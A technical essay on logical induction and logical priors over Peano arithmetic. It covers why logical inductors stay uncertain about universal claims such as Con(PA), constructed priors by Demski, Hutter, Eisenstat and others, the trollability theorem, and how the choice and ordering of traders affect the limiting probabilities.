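As n grows, the observations eliminate more of the 0.75, and the denominator falls towards 0.25. The law has probability 0.40 when the denominator reaches 0.50, and 0.67 when it reaches 0.30. The probability of the law tends to 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 and never gets higher, because no observation of the form B(n) can eliminate the rival.

The figures are only illustrative. The theorems imply some ceiling below 1 for every logical inductor over PA, but they do not determine how high it is. If the law had probability 0.01 and the rival 0.09, no number of confirmed instances would raise the law's probability above 0.10.

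Predictions do not have the same problem, because the limit theorem that Norton describes requires only that the law have a positive prior. The reasoner becomes almost certain that the next raven and the million after it will be black, while the probability that all ravens are black stays below 0.80.

Adding all the instances as axioms wouldn't help either. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the reasoner conditions on one more sentence each day from an easily written list, the resulting prices form a logical inductor over the base theory plus the whole list. PA together with B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on still doesn't prove the law, because the rival is consistent. By non-dogmatism, the new inductor's limit for the law is again below 1.

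### What logical inductors learn about bounded claims

Logical inductors do much better on bounded claims, such as "PA yields no contradiction within f(n) symbols". The theorem on belief in finitistic consistency shows that the price of this claim on day n tends to 1 for every computable function f. Each such claim is a theorem, because a finite search through all proofs of that length would verify it. It is also short enough to write down early, since the sentence can describe f by a program instead of spelling out the number f(n). If the price stayed well below 1 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and profit as the proofs arrived.

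The result extends to any consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, including theories stronger than the base theory. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over PA comes to assign high probability to the claim that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction within any computable length bound.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these two results are unimpressive on their own, because a naive rule that trusts every theory until someone finds a contradiction would achieve them too. But that rule might trust an inconsistent theory for an extremely long time. By a further theorem, if a program can quickly list inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even when the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

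Parallel theorems concern the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Given an easily generated list of programs that all halt, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth program halts" tends to 1, however long the programs run. If the list instead contains only programs that the base theory proves never halt, the price tends to 0.

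The harder case is a program that runs forever although the base theory can't prove it, such as one that searches for a contradiction in PA and stops if it finds one. Non-dogmatism implies that the limiting probability that this program halts is positive. Yet the theorem on learning not to anticipate halting implies that the probability assigned on day n to "it halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for every computable f.

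None of this bears on Con(PA) itself. PA proves or refutes each bounded claim, so all completions of PA agree on these claims. Learning that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols therefore rules out none of the completions that contain the negation of Con(PA).

Whether this is good enough depends on what the probabilities are used for. Bounded claims are enough to predict what any actual computer will print, but they don't help a mathematician decide whether to accept Con(PA) as an axiom, because Con(PA) has consequences that don't follow from any collection of bounded claims.

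### A prior that becomes certain of laws

Hutter and colleagues construct a non-dogmatic prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition. They work in higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties as well as individuals.

The first obstacle is that Gaifman's condition conflicts with complete open-mindedness even in tiny languages. In a language with one name, a, and one property, p, the sentence "a has p, but something lacks p" is true in a world with two objects, where a has p and the other object, which has no name, lacks it. But Gaifman's condition requires the sentence to have the same probability as "a has p, but a named object lacks p". The only named object is a, which can't both have p and lack it, so the sentence gets probability 0.

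Hutter and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker. They start from a principle of the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, that an event singled out in advance and given probability 0 will not happen. A reasoner who accepts this principle should give positive probability to everything that might be true. Their Cournot condition requires positive probability only for sentences that have a "separating" model, roughly one where every true existence claim has a named example.

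They build their prior as follows:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model, as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ and so on.
2. For each sentence χᵢ, choose one separating model in which it is true, and give that model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, and so on, and they add up to 1.
3. Let the probability of any sentence be the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

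The prior satisfies the Cournot condition because χᵢ has probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)). It satisfies Gaifman's condition because it puts all its weight on separating models, where a universal claim is true whenever all its named instances are.

Their corollary on learning in the limit is that if a prior satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives a law about the natural numbers positive probability, then the law's probability tends to 1 as the reasoner conditions on more and more of its instances. In the raven example, Gaifman's condition reduces the rival's probability from 0.05 to 0. If the law still has probability 0.20, the denominator falls to 0.20 instead of 0.25, and the ratio tends to 1.

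Observing black ravens can raise the probability that all ravens are black only if that probability starts above 0. Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with a "naive" prior that treats every possible pattern of black and non-black ravens of a given length as equally likely. Under this prior, the next raven has a probability of 1/2 of being black, however many black ravens have been seen. The law that all ravens are black has probability 0, so the reasoner is always certain that a non-black raven exists. Logical inductors avoid this failure because they give the law positive probability, which a long run of black ravens raises.

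Hutter and colleagues also prove a converse. If a prior can become certain, in the limit, of every universal hypothesis that has a separating model, it must satisfy both the Gaifman and the Cournot conditions. This is perhaps the best argument for Gaifman's condition, because anyone who wants a reasoner to learn all such hypotheses with certainty must accept the condition.

However, the order of the list and the choice of models are arbitrary. If a law first appears in position 1,000, the construction guarantees it a prior probability of only about one in a million, and the corollary sets no limit on how many instances it will take to overcome that low prior.

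The construction also requires knowing which sentences have separating models, and no program can decide that. Hutter and colleagues therefore call an agent that uses their prior "fictitious", and they leave approximating the prior as an open problem. Will Sawin and Abram Demski later proved that no computable approximation exists.

### Is it a mistake to doubt the universal claim?

Defenders of logical induction can reply that the reasoner is right to be unsure. In *How much is known about the inference rules of logical induction* (2020), Eigil Rischel asked whether a logical inductor's probability for a universal claim tends to 1 as it updates on more instances. Donald Hobson answered that it does not, because a logical inductor cannot tell whether its sentences are about the standard numbers or a nonstandard model. A claim might hold for every standard number but fail for a nonstandard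 one.

A commenter then asked why some traders could not specialise in the standard numbers and ignore the others. Hobson replied that no formula is true of exactly the standard numbers. To prove this by induction, suppose that in some nonstandard model of PA a formula S(x) were true of the standard numbers and nothing else. Then S(0) would be true, and whenever S held of x it would hold of x + 1. The axioms of PA include induction for every formula in the language, so S would hold of every element of the model, including the nonstandard ones, which contradicts the assumption.

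Adding axioms would not solve the problem. If Con(PA) becomes an axiom, its probability rises to 1, but the enlarged theory has its own consistency sentence, which it can't prove if it is consistent. All the instances of that new sentence are theorems, and its limiting probability is again below 1. Second-order logic, which can quantify over all sets of numbers, has axioms that only the standard numbers satisfy. But no program can list everything that follows from those axioms, so no deductive process could supply all of those consequences.

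Gaifman's condition is easy to meet for Con(PA) alone. Hobson describes a rule that searches for a counterexample to a universal claim and raises the claim's probability towards 1 as long as it finds none. In the limit, the rule assigns probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, though along the way it gives very high probabilities to false ones whose counterexamples are large. But no computable method can combine this convergence with coherence over all the sentences of arithmetic.

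Doubt about universal claims also has a practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their theorem on conditioning depends on this doubt. A logician who wants to study the consistent theory PA + ¬Con(PA) can condition a logical inductor on ¬Con(PA). A prior over PA that satisfies Gaifman's condition does not allow this, because it gives ¬Con(PA) probability 0.

Supporters of Gaifman's condition have a good answer for arithmetic. People who ask whether PA is consistent are asking about finite proofs, and every finite proof has an ordinary number as its code. They know that the numerals name everything they are talking about, even though PA can't express this. On this account, a probability of 0.30 for Con(PA) reflects a limitation of first-order axioms rather than real doubt about whether a contradiction exists. The answer assumes that "the ordinary numbers" has a definite meaning,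 which some philosophers dispute.

Which position is better for the predicate B depends on what B describes. If B(n) records an observation made on day n, and every day has an ordinary number, then the rival to the law requires an exception on a day that never comes. Giving that rival a probability of 0.05 serves no purpose, though it doesn't harm predictions. If B describes a population that the numerals may not cover, such as swans that no one will ever observe, then a reasoner who has seen only white swans should keep some doubt about the rest.

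Even the result of Hutter and colleagues depends on which names the language contains. Their logic leaves out an operator that turns a description into a name, such as "the x for which B fails". In the model where B fails only at c, that phrase would name c, and "the successor of the x for which B fails" would name the next element. Similar descriptions would name every other nonstandard element. The model would then count as separating for numbers, and Gaifman's condition would no longer exclude it. Hutter and colleagues say that their corollary would then fail, and that no amount of evidence could make the reasoner certain of a law about the natural numbers. So the condition makes a reasoner ignore nonstandard numbers only if the language has names for standard numbers alone.

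The defence of doubt is also incomplete, because it explains why a reasoner with only first-order axioms might be uncertain about Con(PA) but not how uncertain it should be. The axioms can't exclude nonstandard models, but that is no reason to give those models 99 per cent of the probability.

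## The view that the prior should be constructed on stated principles

Gaifman's condition picks out a single prior over PA, but no computable process can converge to it. One can also define a prior with a random procedure that builds a completion of PA. The probability of a sentence is then the chance that the completion contains it. This gives every sentence a definite probability, including Con(PA), and anyone who dislikes the result can look for the step in the procedure that produced it.

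Solomonoff's universal semimeasure is also an explicit prior, but conditioning it on the axioms of PA does not work. *The two update problem part 2* considers replacing its programs with machines that have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program stops. Such machines could produce completions of PA, but no computable procedure could approximate the resulting mixture. The priors in this section instead build consistency into the drawing procedure.

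### Drawing sentences, then programs

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, builds a theory from random sentences:

1. Choose a random grammar that can produce every sentence and produces short ones more often than long ones.
2. Start a list of accepted sentences. Demski starts with an empty list, but starting with the axioms of PA gives a prior over completions of PA.
3. Draw a sentence. Add it to the list if it is consistent with everything already there, and otherwise discard it.
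4. Repeat step 3 forever.

As long as the list leaves φ open, each draw has the same positive chance of producing φ, which the procedure would then accept. So with probability 1, the list settles φ after finitely many draws. Theorems never contradict the list, so the procedure eventually accepts all of them. The finished list is therefore a completion, which makes the probabilities coherent.

The prior is also undogmatic, because any sentence consistent with the starting list could be drawn first. The version over PA therefore gives Con(PA) a probability below 1 and violates Gaifman's condition.

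No program can always tell whether a list is consistent, so Demski approximates the prior by running the procedure many times. Each run stops when it accepts φ or its negation, and each new run spends longer than the last searching for contradictions. Undetected contradictions become rarer, and the fraction of runs that accept φ converges to φ's probability under the prior.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, draw programs instead of sentences. They feed random bits to a universal computer and read its output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. They add the whole list if it is consistent with everything accepted so far, and otherwise discard it and draw again.

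The change matters for theories with infinitely many axioms. A short program can print the entire induction scheme of PA, which contains an axiom for every formula, so the procedure has a reasonable chance of accepting the whole scheme at once. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains that this was the main advance over drawing sentences.

If φ is consistent with the base theory, and the shortest program that prints φ and nothing else is k bits long, this prior gives φ a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ. The Occam bound for logical inductors has the same form but includes an unknown constant. (The value of k still depends on the choice of universal computer.)

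*Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* argues that the program-drawing prior also predicts data at least as well as the universal semimeasure, up to a constant factor, and that the reverse is false. The argument resembles the one for logical inductors and again relies on the completions of PA. The proof requires extending the semimeasure from finite strings to sets of infinite sequences, and a commenter objected that the post never specifies how to do this.

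### The effect of notation

These procedures reward short sentences, so their results depend on how the language expresses things. Suppose that only φ and its negation matter, that each extra symbol halves a sentence's weight, and that the negation is one symbol longer. Whichever of the two the procedure draws first settles the question, so

P(φ) = 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

Allowing extra negation signs leaves the odds at two to one. The sentences equivalent to φ then have relative weights 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 4/3, while those equivalent to its negation have weights 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on, which add up to 2/3.

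Now consider a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one, and let φ be the sentence that this program halts. In a language with a basic symbol for "halts", φ is shorter than its negation and gets 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for the consistency of PA. If the basic symbol instead means "runs forever", φ needs the negation sign, so it gets 1/3 and the consistency of PA gets 2/3. The two languages can express the same claims, and switching between them adds no information about PA.

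One could stipulate that a sentence and its negation always have equal weight. Both languages would then give φ a probability of 1/2 in this example, but the probabilities of other claims would still depend on the language. Suppose one language has two basic sentences, p and q, and the procedure settles each with a fair coin toss, so "p and q" has probability 1/4. A second language might have a single symbol r for the same claim, and a coin toss would give it 1/2.

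In ordinary science, enough data can make the differences that notation introduces into a prior unimportant. But there may be no further evidence about an independent sentence, so the notation can permanently affect the probability it receives. Someone who defends a constructed prior therefore has to defend the choice of language as well as the procedure.

### What a workshop asked of a prior

At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano, Jeremy Hahn and others tried to say what a good prior should do beyond being coherent. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, imagines a mathematician who can consider only a finite set S of sentences at a time, and lists four properties:

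1. A program can compute the prior from S, and can quickly approximate the effect of conditioning on a new axiom.
2. As S grows to include every sentence, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which sentences join S.
3. A sentence of length ℓ has probability at least 2^(−ℓ), unless coherence forces its probability to be 0.
4. After conditioning on the claim that 90 per cent of a long list of sentences are true, each sentence on the list has a probability of about 0.90, unless coherence requires something else.

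The second property rules out the prior that may seem most neutral, which gives equal probability to every consistent way of assigning true and false to the sentences in S. If S contains only A and its negation, A gets probability 1/2. But if S also contains ten sentences of the form "A and C", each with a different unrelated claim C, the probability of A rises above 0.999, although nobody has learned anything about A. This happens because the ten sentences can be true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways if A is true, but must all be false if A is false, so A is true in 1,024 of the 1,025 consistent assignments.

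Adding sentences of the form "not A and C" would lower A's probability again. One could therefore add sentences in an order that moves it up and down forever, so the method has no limit independent of the order.

Demski's sentence-drawing prior has the second and third properties, according to Hahn, but it would be difficult to compute quickly. Christiano noticed that it also seems to lack the fourth. To see why, suppose the procedure has accepted the claim that exactly nine of ten unrelated sentences are true, and that it then settles the ten from shortest to longest by tossing fair coins. The first sentence is false with probability 1/2, and in that case the other nine must all be true. The second is false with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. The probabilities of truth must average 0.90, but the shortest sentence gets only 0.50.

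Hahn's example has 10¹⁰⁰ sentences, of which exactly 90 per cent are true. The procedure tosses coins for roughly the first 2 × 10⁹⁹ sentences it reaches. By then it has used up all 10⁹⁹ permitted falsehoods, so the rest must be true. Conditioning on the 90 per cent claim has the same effect as accepting it at the start, because fair coins would almost never produce 90 per cent, so nearly all the claim's probability comes from runs that draw the claim itself. As a result, the prior gives about 0.50 to every sentence on the list with a short description, including sentences about enormous numbers that have a compact formula.

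A defender might reply that exceptions to mathematical patterns often do come early. For example, 2 is the first prime number and the only even one. But the prior makes exceptions more likely among short sentences even when those sentences have no logical connection with anything else, and in that case there is no particular reason to expect exceptions there.

The workshop considered several remedies but finished none of them. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent prior that maximises a measure of uncertainty in which short sentences count for more. Another proposal, which Hahn thought the most promising, was to condition instead on the claim that a sentence chosen at random from the list, with more weight on short ones, is true with probability 0.90. The language of arithmetic cannot refer to those weights, so this would require adding symbols for them.

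### Good limits and poor odds

A prior may be reasonable as a limit and still be of little help along the way. *Inductive Coherence* points out that an approximation can give a decidable sentence any probability at all until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and still have a coherent limit. The paper therefore adds requirements on the probabilities Pₙ that an approximation gives on day n. They apply to lists of sentences that a program can write down quickly:

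- The probability Pₙ of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence φₙ on a list provably implies the next, Pₙ(φₙ) converges.
- If, for every n, the base theory proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 1. (It need not prove which one.)

An approximation that meets all three is inductively coherent. For example, suppose every φₙ is a theorem, and ψₙ and χₙ are both plain contradictions. The first and third requirements then imply that Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, even if the proof of φₙ is far too long to find by day n.

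The paper gives an inductively coherent approximation to the program-drawing prior. On day n, the approximation draws 2ⁿ programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps, and discards any whose output it can prove inconsistent in at most 2ⁿ symbols. Once n is large, a short program that prints a list of theorems will almost certainly be among those drawn. Theorems don't contradict the base theory, so the approximation accepts the whole list, including theorems it could not yet prove.

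This works for patterns without exceptions, but many mathematical patterns are statistical. The paper concedes that there is no reason to expect an inductively coherent approximation to give a probability of 0.10 to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turns this kind of case into a test. In many naturally occurring collections of numbers, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for the digit 1. This is Benford's law, and the powers of 3 provably follow it.

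The test uses powers of 3 that grow extremely fast, written 3↑ⁿ3. The first is 3³ = 27, and the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. A method passes the test if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows, while it runs too briefly to compute the digits. The test assumes that these first digits follow Benford's law and that no quick method can predict them better than that law does.

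A program could pass the test by having the answer written into it, so the paper also defines a general version. It covers every easily recognised list of decidable sentences whose truth values no fast program can distinguish from the tosses of a biased coin. The paper gives an algorithm that passes this version. To assign a probability to a new sentence, the algorithm searches for a class that a short program can pick out and that contains both the new sentence and earlier ones. It then checks whether other short programs can pick out a part of the class where the proportion of true sentences is noticeably different. If they can't, it uses the proportion of true sentences among the earlier members of the class as the probability.

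That algorithm is not designed to be coherent in the limit, while approximations to the program-drawing prior are coherent in the limit but probably fail the test. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* conjectures that they fail because their procedure favours programs that make no guesses, which provide no odds. A program that guesses many digits will eventually get one wrong, and the procedure then discards everything the program printed.

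The test does not count against the constructed prior as a limit, because every claim about these digits is decidable and so all coherent priors over PA agree about them. Someone could accept the program-drawing prior as the right limit and still want a different method of approaching it. Logical inductors have the advantage that they both learn the frequencies of sequences that look random and are coherent in the limit.

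### Updating a computable prior on theorems

An attractive alternative is to fix one computable prior in advance and then learn each theorem by ordinary conditioning. Such a reasoner would need no traders. Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) that this plan can go badly wrong, because someone who chooses which theorems to prove can manipulate the reasoner without ever saying anything false. The theorem makes four assumptions:

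- A program can compute the prior P.
- P obeys the laws of probability as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned, though it may miss consequences that depend on quantifiers.
- P gives no theorem of PA probability 0.
- The reasoner learns a theorem by conditioning P on the theorem itself.

Then for any sentence φ with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, some sequence of theorems of PA drives the probability of φ arbitrarily close to 0, and another drives it arbitrarily close to 1.

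Demski credits the proof mainly to Garrabrant. Its first step is to find a theorem ψ to which the reasoner assigns a probability of at most 1/2 given φ. If no such theorem existed, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given φ, and every sentence that PA refutes would have one below 1/2. Since P is computable, a program could then use these probabilities to sort all sentences into two classes, with the theorems in one and the refutable sentences in the other. No program can do that, so a suitable ψ must exist.

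Now show the reasoner a proof of "φ implies ψ", which is a theorem because ψ is. This eliminates the cases in which φ is true and ψ false, but none of the cases in which φ is false. The new odds on φ are therefore

P(φ and ψ) / P(not φ) ≤ ½ · P(φ) / P(not φ).

The updated prior satisfies the same assumptions, so the trick can be repeated. If φ starts with probability 1/2, one such theorem lowers it to 1/3 or less, and ten lower it to below 0.001. Theorems of the form "not φ implies ψ" raise the probability of φ in the same way.

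Demski compares the effect to learning the Banach–Tarski theorem, that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. The theorem depends on the axiom of choice, and learning it may make someone doubt the axiom. The reasoner in the proof hears one surprising consequence after another, but only because someone has selected them.

The problem also arises for sentences that can be proved or disproved. A reasoner might become almost certain that φ is false shortly before seeing a proof of φ. This can happen even without a hostile teacher, because a reasoner who chooses which theorems to prove next might pick a misleading order by accident.

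A commenter suggested that the prover could follow each theorem of the form "φ implies ψ" with a matching one for "not φ", which should keep the probability within some range. That might help, but the reasoner's beliefs would then depend on the prover supplying those matching theorems. Conditioning on the fact that ψ is provable, instead of on ψ itself, does not solve the problem either. Demski proves a similar result for that rule, under somewhat different assumptions.

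Logical inductors avoid this problem because they do not learn theorems by conditioning a fixed computable prior. Their prices converge for every deductive process, whatever order it lists the theorems in.

### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes a way, found by Sam Eisenstat, to keep conditioning and avoid the manipulation. Eisenstat's prior draws sentences by the old procedure but with a weaker check, discarding a sentence only if "and", "or" and "not" are enough to show that it contradicts the sentences already drawn. A program can always carry out this check and can therefore compute the prior to any chosen accuracy.

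The new approach treats the random sequence as the order in which the reasoner will hear about true sentences. When the nth theorem ψ arrives, the reasoner conditions on "the nth sentence in the sequence is ψ", which is more specific than ψ. Conditioning on this more specific statement avoids the fourth assumption of Demski's theorem. After n theorems, the reasoner has the same beliefs as one who starts the procedure with those n theorems already accepted.

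As long as the accepted theorems leave φ open, the next sentence drawn could be φ or its negation. If each has a weight of 0.001 in the random grammar, the probability of φ stays between 0.001 and 0.999, no matter which theorems arrive.

The probabilities also converge. Suppose again that φ has weight 0.001, and choose a finite set of sentences, including φ and its negation, large enough that the sentences outside it have a combined weight of 0.00001. While φ remains open, each draw is at least a hundred times as likely to produce φ as to produce a sentence outside the set. The probability that the procedure settles φ before it draws an outside sentence is therefore about 0.99 or more.

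The sentences in the set can be assigned true and false in only finitely many ways, so after some day the arriving theorems will have ruled out every combination they ever will. From then on, new theorems can change the probability of φ by only about 0.01. A large enough set makes the possible change as small as one likes.

If the reasoner eventually hears every theorem of PA, the limit is a coherent prior over completions of PA that does not depend on the order in which the theorems arrived. The convergence theorem for logical inductors does not guarantee this independence. The limit is the prior from Demski's original procedure, started with the theorems of PA already on the list. It therefore depends on notation in the same way and has the same trouble with the claim that 90 per cent of a list is true.

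Commenters on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, pointed out other drawbacks. The weights of all sentences add up to 1, so fewer than a thousand sentences can have a weight above 0.001. For the others, the guaranteed range is wider than 0.001 to 0.999, and a well-chosen order of theorems may still produce very large swings before the probabilities settle. The check for contradictions is also weak, so until the relevant theorems arrive, the reasoner will give some probability to inconsistent combinations of sentences.

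A reasoner with Eisenstat's prior also never learns how somebody is choosing the theorems it is shown. If a person drew balls from a pit and showed you only the blue ones, you would soon expect the next ball you saw to be blue, whatever you thought about the pit as a whole. The reasoner instead keeps expecting sentences from the same fixed distribution, however one-sided the selection has been, and this is part of what protects it from manipulation.

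*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to let such a reasoner learn patterns by sampling programs. If these programs printed endless lists of sentences, φ might appear later than any deadline set in advance, so one could no longer compute its probability to a chosen accuracy within a known time. The post therefore uses programs that inspect a list of sentences and accept or reject it within a time limit. Programs that fit the theorems so far gain influence, and the method drops those that do not. The method remains unfinished, partly because a program may fit all the theorems so far and later reject both φ and its negation.

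Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* asks for a "thin" logical prior, which takes into account only a fixed set of logical facts, however long one spends computing it. Further facts should enter only when the reasoner explicitly conditions on them. Logical inductors do not work this way, because their traders carry out long calculations and move the prices accordingly. Even if one conditions only on a fixed set of axioms, the price for a distant binary digit of π is about 0.50 early on and close to 0 or 1 much later. This matters to Benson-Tilsen because a reasoner whose prior changes in this way may later reject plans that it now considers best. Eisenstat's prior partly meets the requirement, because computing it more precisely does not bring in new theorems. But a thin prior must also be informative enough to predict the consequences of different plans, and how to achieve both is an open problem.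 Requiring a thin prior is also quite different from placing a requirement on the limit, since a fully coherent prior already gives every theorem probability 1.

### Why the limit cannot simply be announced

Even if someone found the ideal prior over completions of PA and could look up its values, a market that used those values as fixed prices from the first day would fail the logical induction criterion. Appel (2018) proves this in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*.

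The proof uses a branching tree of sentences that PA never settles. Exactly one of the two sentences at the first level is true, exactly one of the four at the second level, and exactly one of the 2ᵐ at level m. One can think of them as the possible opening strings of an unknown bit sequence. (Appel first built the tree from statements about consistency, but a commenter noticed that some of those imply others and suggested sentences that avoid the problem.)

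Each day, a trader sells everything it holds and buys one dollar's worth of the next sentence in the tree. Because prices never change, it always sells at the price it paid, so it can never be down more than one dollar. The prices at level m add up to 1, so at least one of the 2ᵐ sentences costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars. At level 10, a dollar buys at least 1,024 shares of that sentence, which would be worth at least 1,024 dollars if the sentence were true, and PA never disproves it. The trader's possible gains therefore grow without bound while its losses do not, so by the definition of the criterion it exploits the market.

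The limit P∞ of a logical inductor is a fixed set of prices, so it does not satisfy the criterion either, even though the sequence of prices that converges to it does.

Appel takes this as a sign that the criterion is too strong, and that seems right. Each of these trades is fair by the prior's probabilities. The trader profits without limit only in worlds where the cheapest branches keep turning out to be true, and such a world may have probability 0. Even in such a world, the trader is usually a dollar behind and only occasionally far ahead.

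Appel suggests two ways to weaken the criterion. One would count a trader as successful only if its gains are unbounded in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require the value of its holdings to tend to infinity, not just reach higher and higher peaks. A commenter doubted that the second change would be enough. A trader could look for a sequence of sentences in which, for each n, the first n are all true with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, and spend 2⁻ⁿ dollars on each of those conjunctions. It would spend at most a dollar in total and get at least one share for each n, so its holdings would grow to infinity if all the sentences were true.

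The result is only a minor problem for the constructed priors, which are meant to describe the beliefs a reasoner should end up with. But it means that anyone who keeps the criterion unchanged needs a market that moves towards the chosen prior.

### Which priors a logical inductor can reach

The theorems about logical inductors give several necessary conditions on the limit of a logical inductor's probabilities. The limit must be coherent, and it must be limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to each probability. It must give positive probability to every consistent theory that a program can list, and it must dominate the universal semimeasure. It must give probability 0 to any single completion that is not limit-computable, such as the set of all truths of arithmetic.

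For a finite list of sentences, however, we can choose any positive fractions that add up to 1 as the limiting prices of the combinations of truth values consistent with PA. The trader with an unlimited budget that can fix the price of Con(PA) can fix all of these prices at once, by buying any combination priced below its target and selling any priced above. The resulting market is still a logical inductor, and its limit has exactly the chosen values. One can prove this first for universal inductors and then extend it to PA by conditioning on PA's theorems, as *What are Universal Inductors again* describes.

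Logical inductors can therefore match any coherent prior over PA arbitrarily closely on finitely many sentences, including the prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition. For any finite list of arithmetical truths, some logical inductor over PA has a limit of at least 0.99 for every sentence on the list. But by Tarski's theorem, no logical inductor can do this for all arithmetical truths at once.

There seems to be no known necessary and sufficient condition for a prior to be the limit of a logical inductor. Even simple questions about the set of limits are difficult. For example, commenters on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* left open whether a mixture of two limits in computable proportions, such as an equal average, must also be a limit. The program-drawing prior satisfies the necessary conditions above, but nobody seems to have settled whether some logical inductor converges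 to it.

The logical induction criterion does little to prevent someone from constructing a prior on stated principles, at least for a finite list of sentences. Someone who wants a particular set of coherent, non-extreme probabilities for those sentences can build a logical inductor that ends up with them, whether their reasons for choosing them are good or bad.

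## The view that the traders amount to an arbitrary prior

A constructed prior gives definite probabilities because somebody has chosen a language and a procedure. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* also ends up with a definite probability for every independent sentence, and a sceptic will say it does so in much the same way. Somebody has to order the traders and decide how much each one may bet. If no proof ever corrects those decisions, they can permanently affect the probability of Con(PA).

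### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm needs a list of all efficient traders, but no program can determine in general which programs finish in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by listing pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the trader for a pair runs its program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid order by then, the trader makes no trades that day. The list therefore contains only efficient traders and includes each of them at least once.

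The algorithm then gives each trader a budget. For a budget of b dollars, it checks every world compatible with the theorems listed so far and scales down the day's order if the order could push the trader's losses, minus its past winnings, above b in any of them. Once a trader has lost its whole budget in a world that was still possible at the time, it never trades again. Nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader might lose before it starts to win, so the algorithm runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-number budget.

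Next, the algorithm adds up the orders of all these copies, weighting the copy of the kth trader with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The copy of the tenth trader with a budget of 3 dollars therefore places only 1/8,192 of its full order. The paper calls the weighted sum the trading firm. The firm can lose at most 2 dollars, which is the sum of every copy's weight times its budget.

Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. It can use a rule that adjusts the price of each sentence by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping the price between 0 and 1. The traders' orders vary continuously with prices, so the rule is continuous too, and Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences that cost 1 dollar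 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world.

These ideal prices may be irrational numbers, which the algorithm cannot write down. It therefore goes through a list of all finite tables of rational prices and uses the first one at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

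The result is a logical inductor because no efficient trader can exploit the market. If one did, its losses would be bounded, so one of its copies would have a large enough budget to trade without restriction. That copy's gains would be unbounded, even after multiplication by a fixed weight. All the other copies together could lose at most 2 dollars, so the firm's gains would also be unbounded, which contradicts the fact that they always stay below a dollar.

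### What somebody has to choose

The proof works for any order of the traders and doesn't need the particular weights. Kosoy (2017), in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, shows in a more abstract setting that any positive weights work, as long as the firm's total possible loss is finite. The order also depends on how one encodes programs, since a trader that is easy to write in one programming language may be long and awkward in another.

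The price search involves another choice. Suppose that on some day the firm would buy a sentence below 0.30, sell it above 0.70, and do nothing in between. Any price from 0.30 to 0.70 is acceptable, and the algorithm uses whichever comes first in its list of price tables. Sentences that the firm does not trade at all get a price of 0. The universal inductor in *What are Universal Inductors again* uses the same firm but searches among full probability distributions.

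Even the restriction to polynomial time is a convention. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they chose it for mathematical convenience and that other bounds would work. According to a theorem in *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, an ordinary logical inductor becomes one that resists exponential-time traders if we keep only its prices on a sparser and sparser sequence of days. Dropping days does not change the limit, and any market that resists exponential-time traders also resists polynomial-time ones. The two kinds of inductor over a given theory therefore have exactly the same possible limits, so letting in exponential-time traders would not rule out any bad limits.

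### What the order of the list can do

The order of the traders can greatly affect the limit, even with the paper's own weights. Take a simple trader that buys 0.66 − p shares of Con(PA) on each day that the price p is below 0.66. Suppose this trader fills the first ten places in the list, which may contain repetitions because many different programs place the same orders.

After weighting, the copies of the first trader on the list can lose up to $1 in total, copies of the second 50 cents, copies of the third 25 cents, and so on. Copies of the first ten traders can therefore lose about $1.998 in total, and copies of all the later traders about $0.002.

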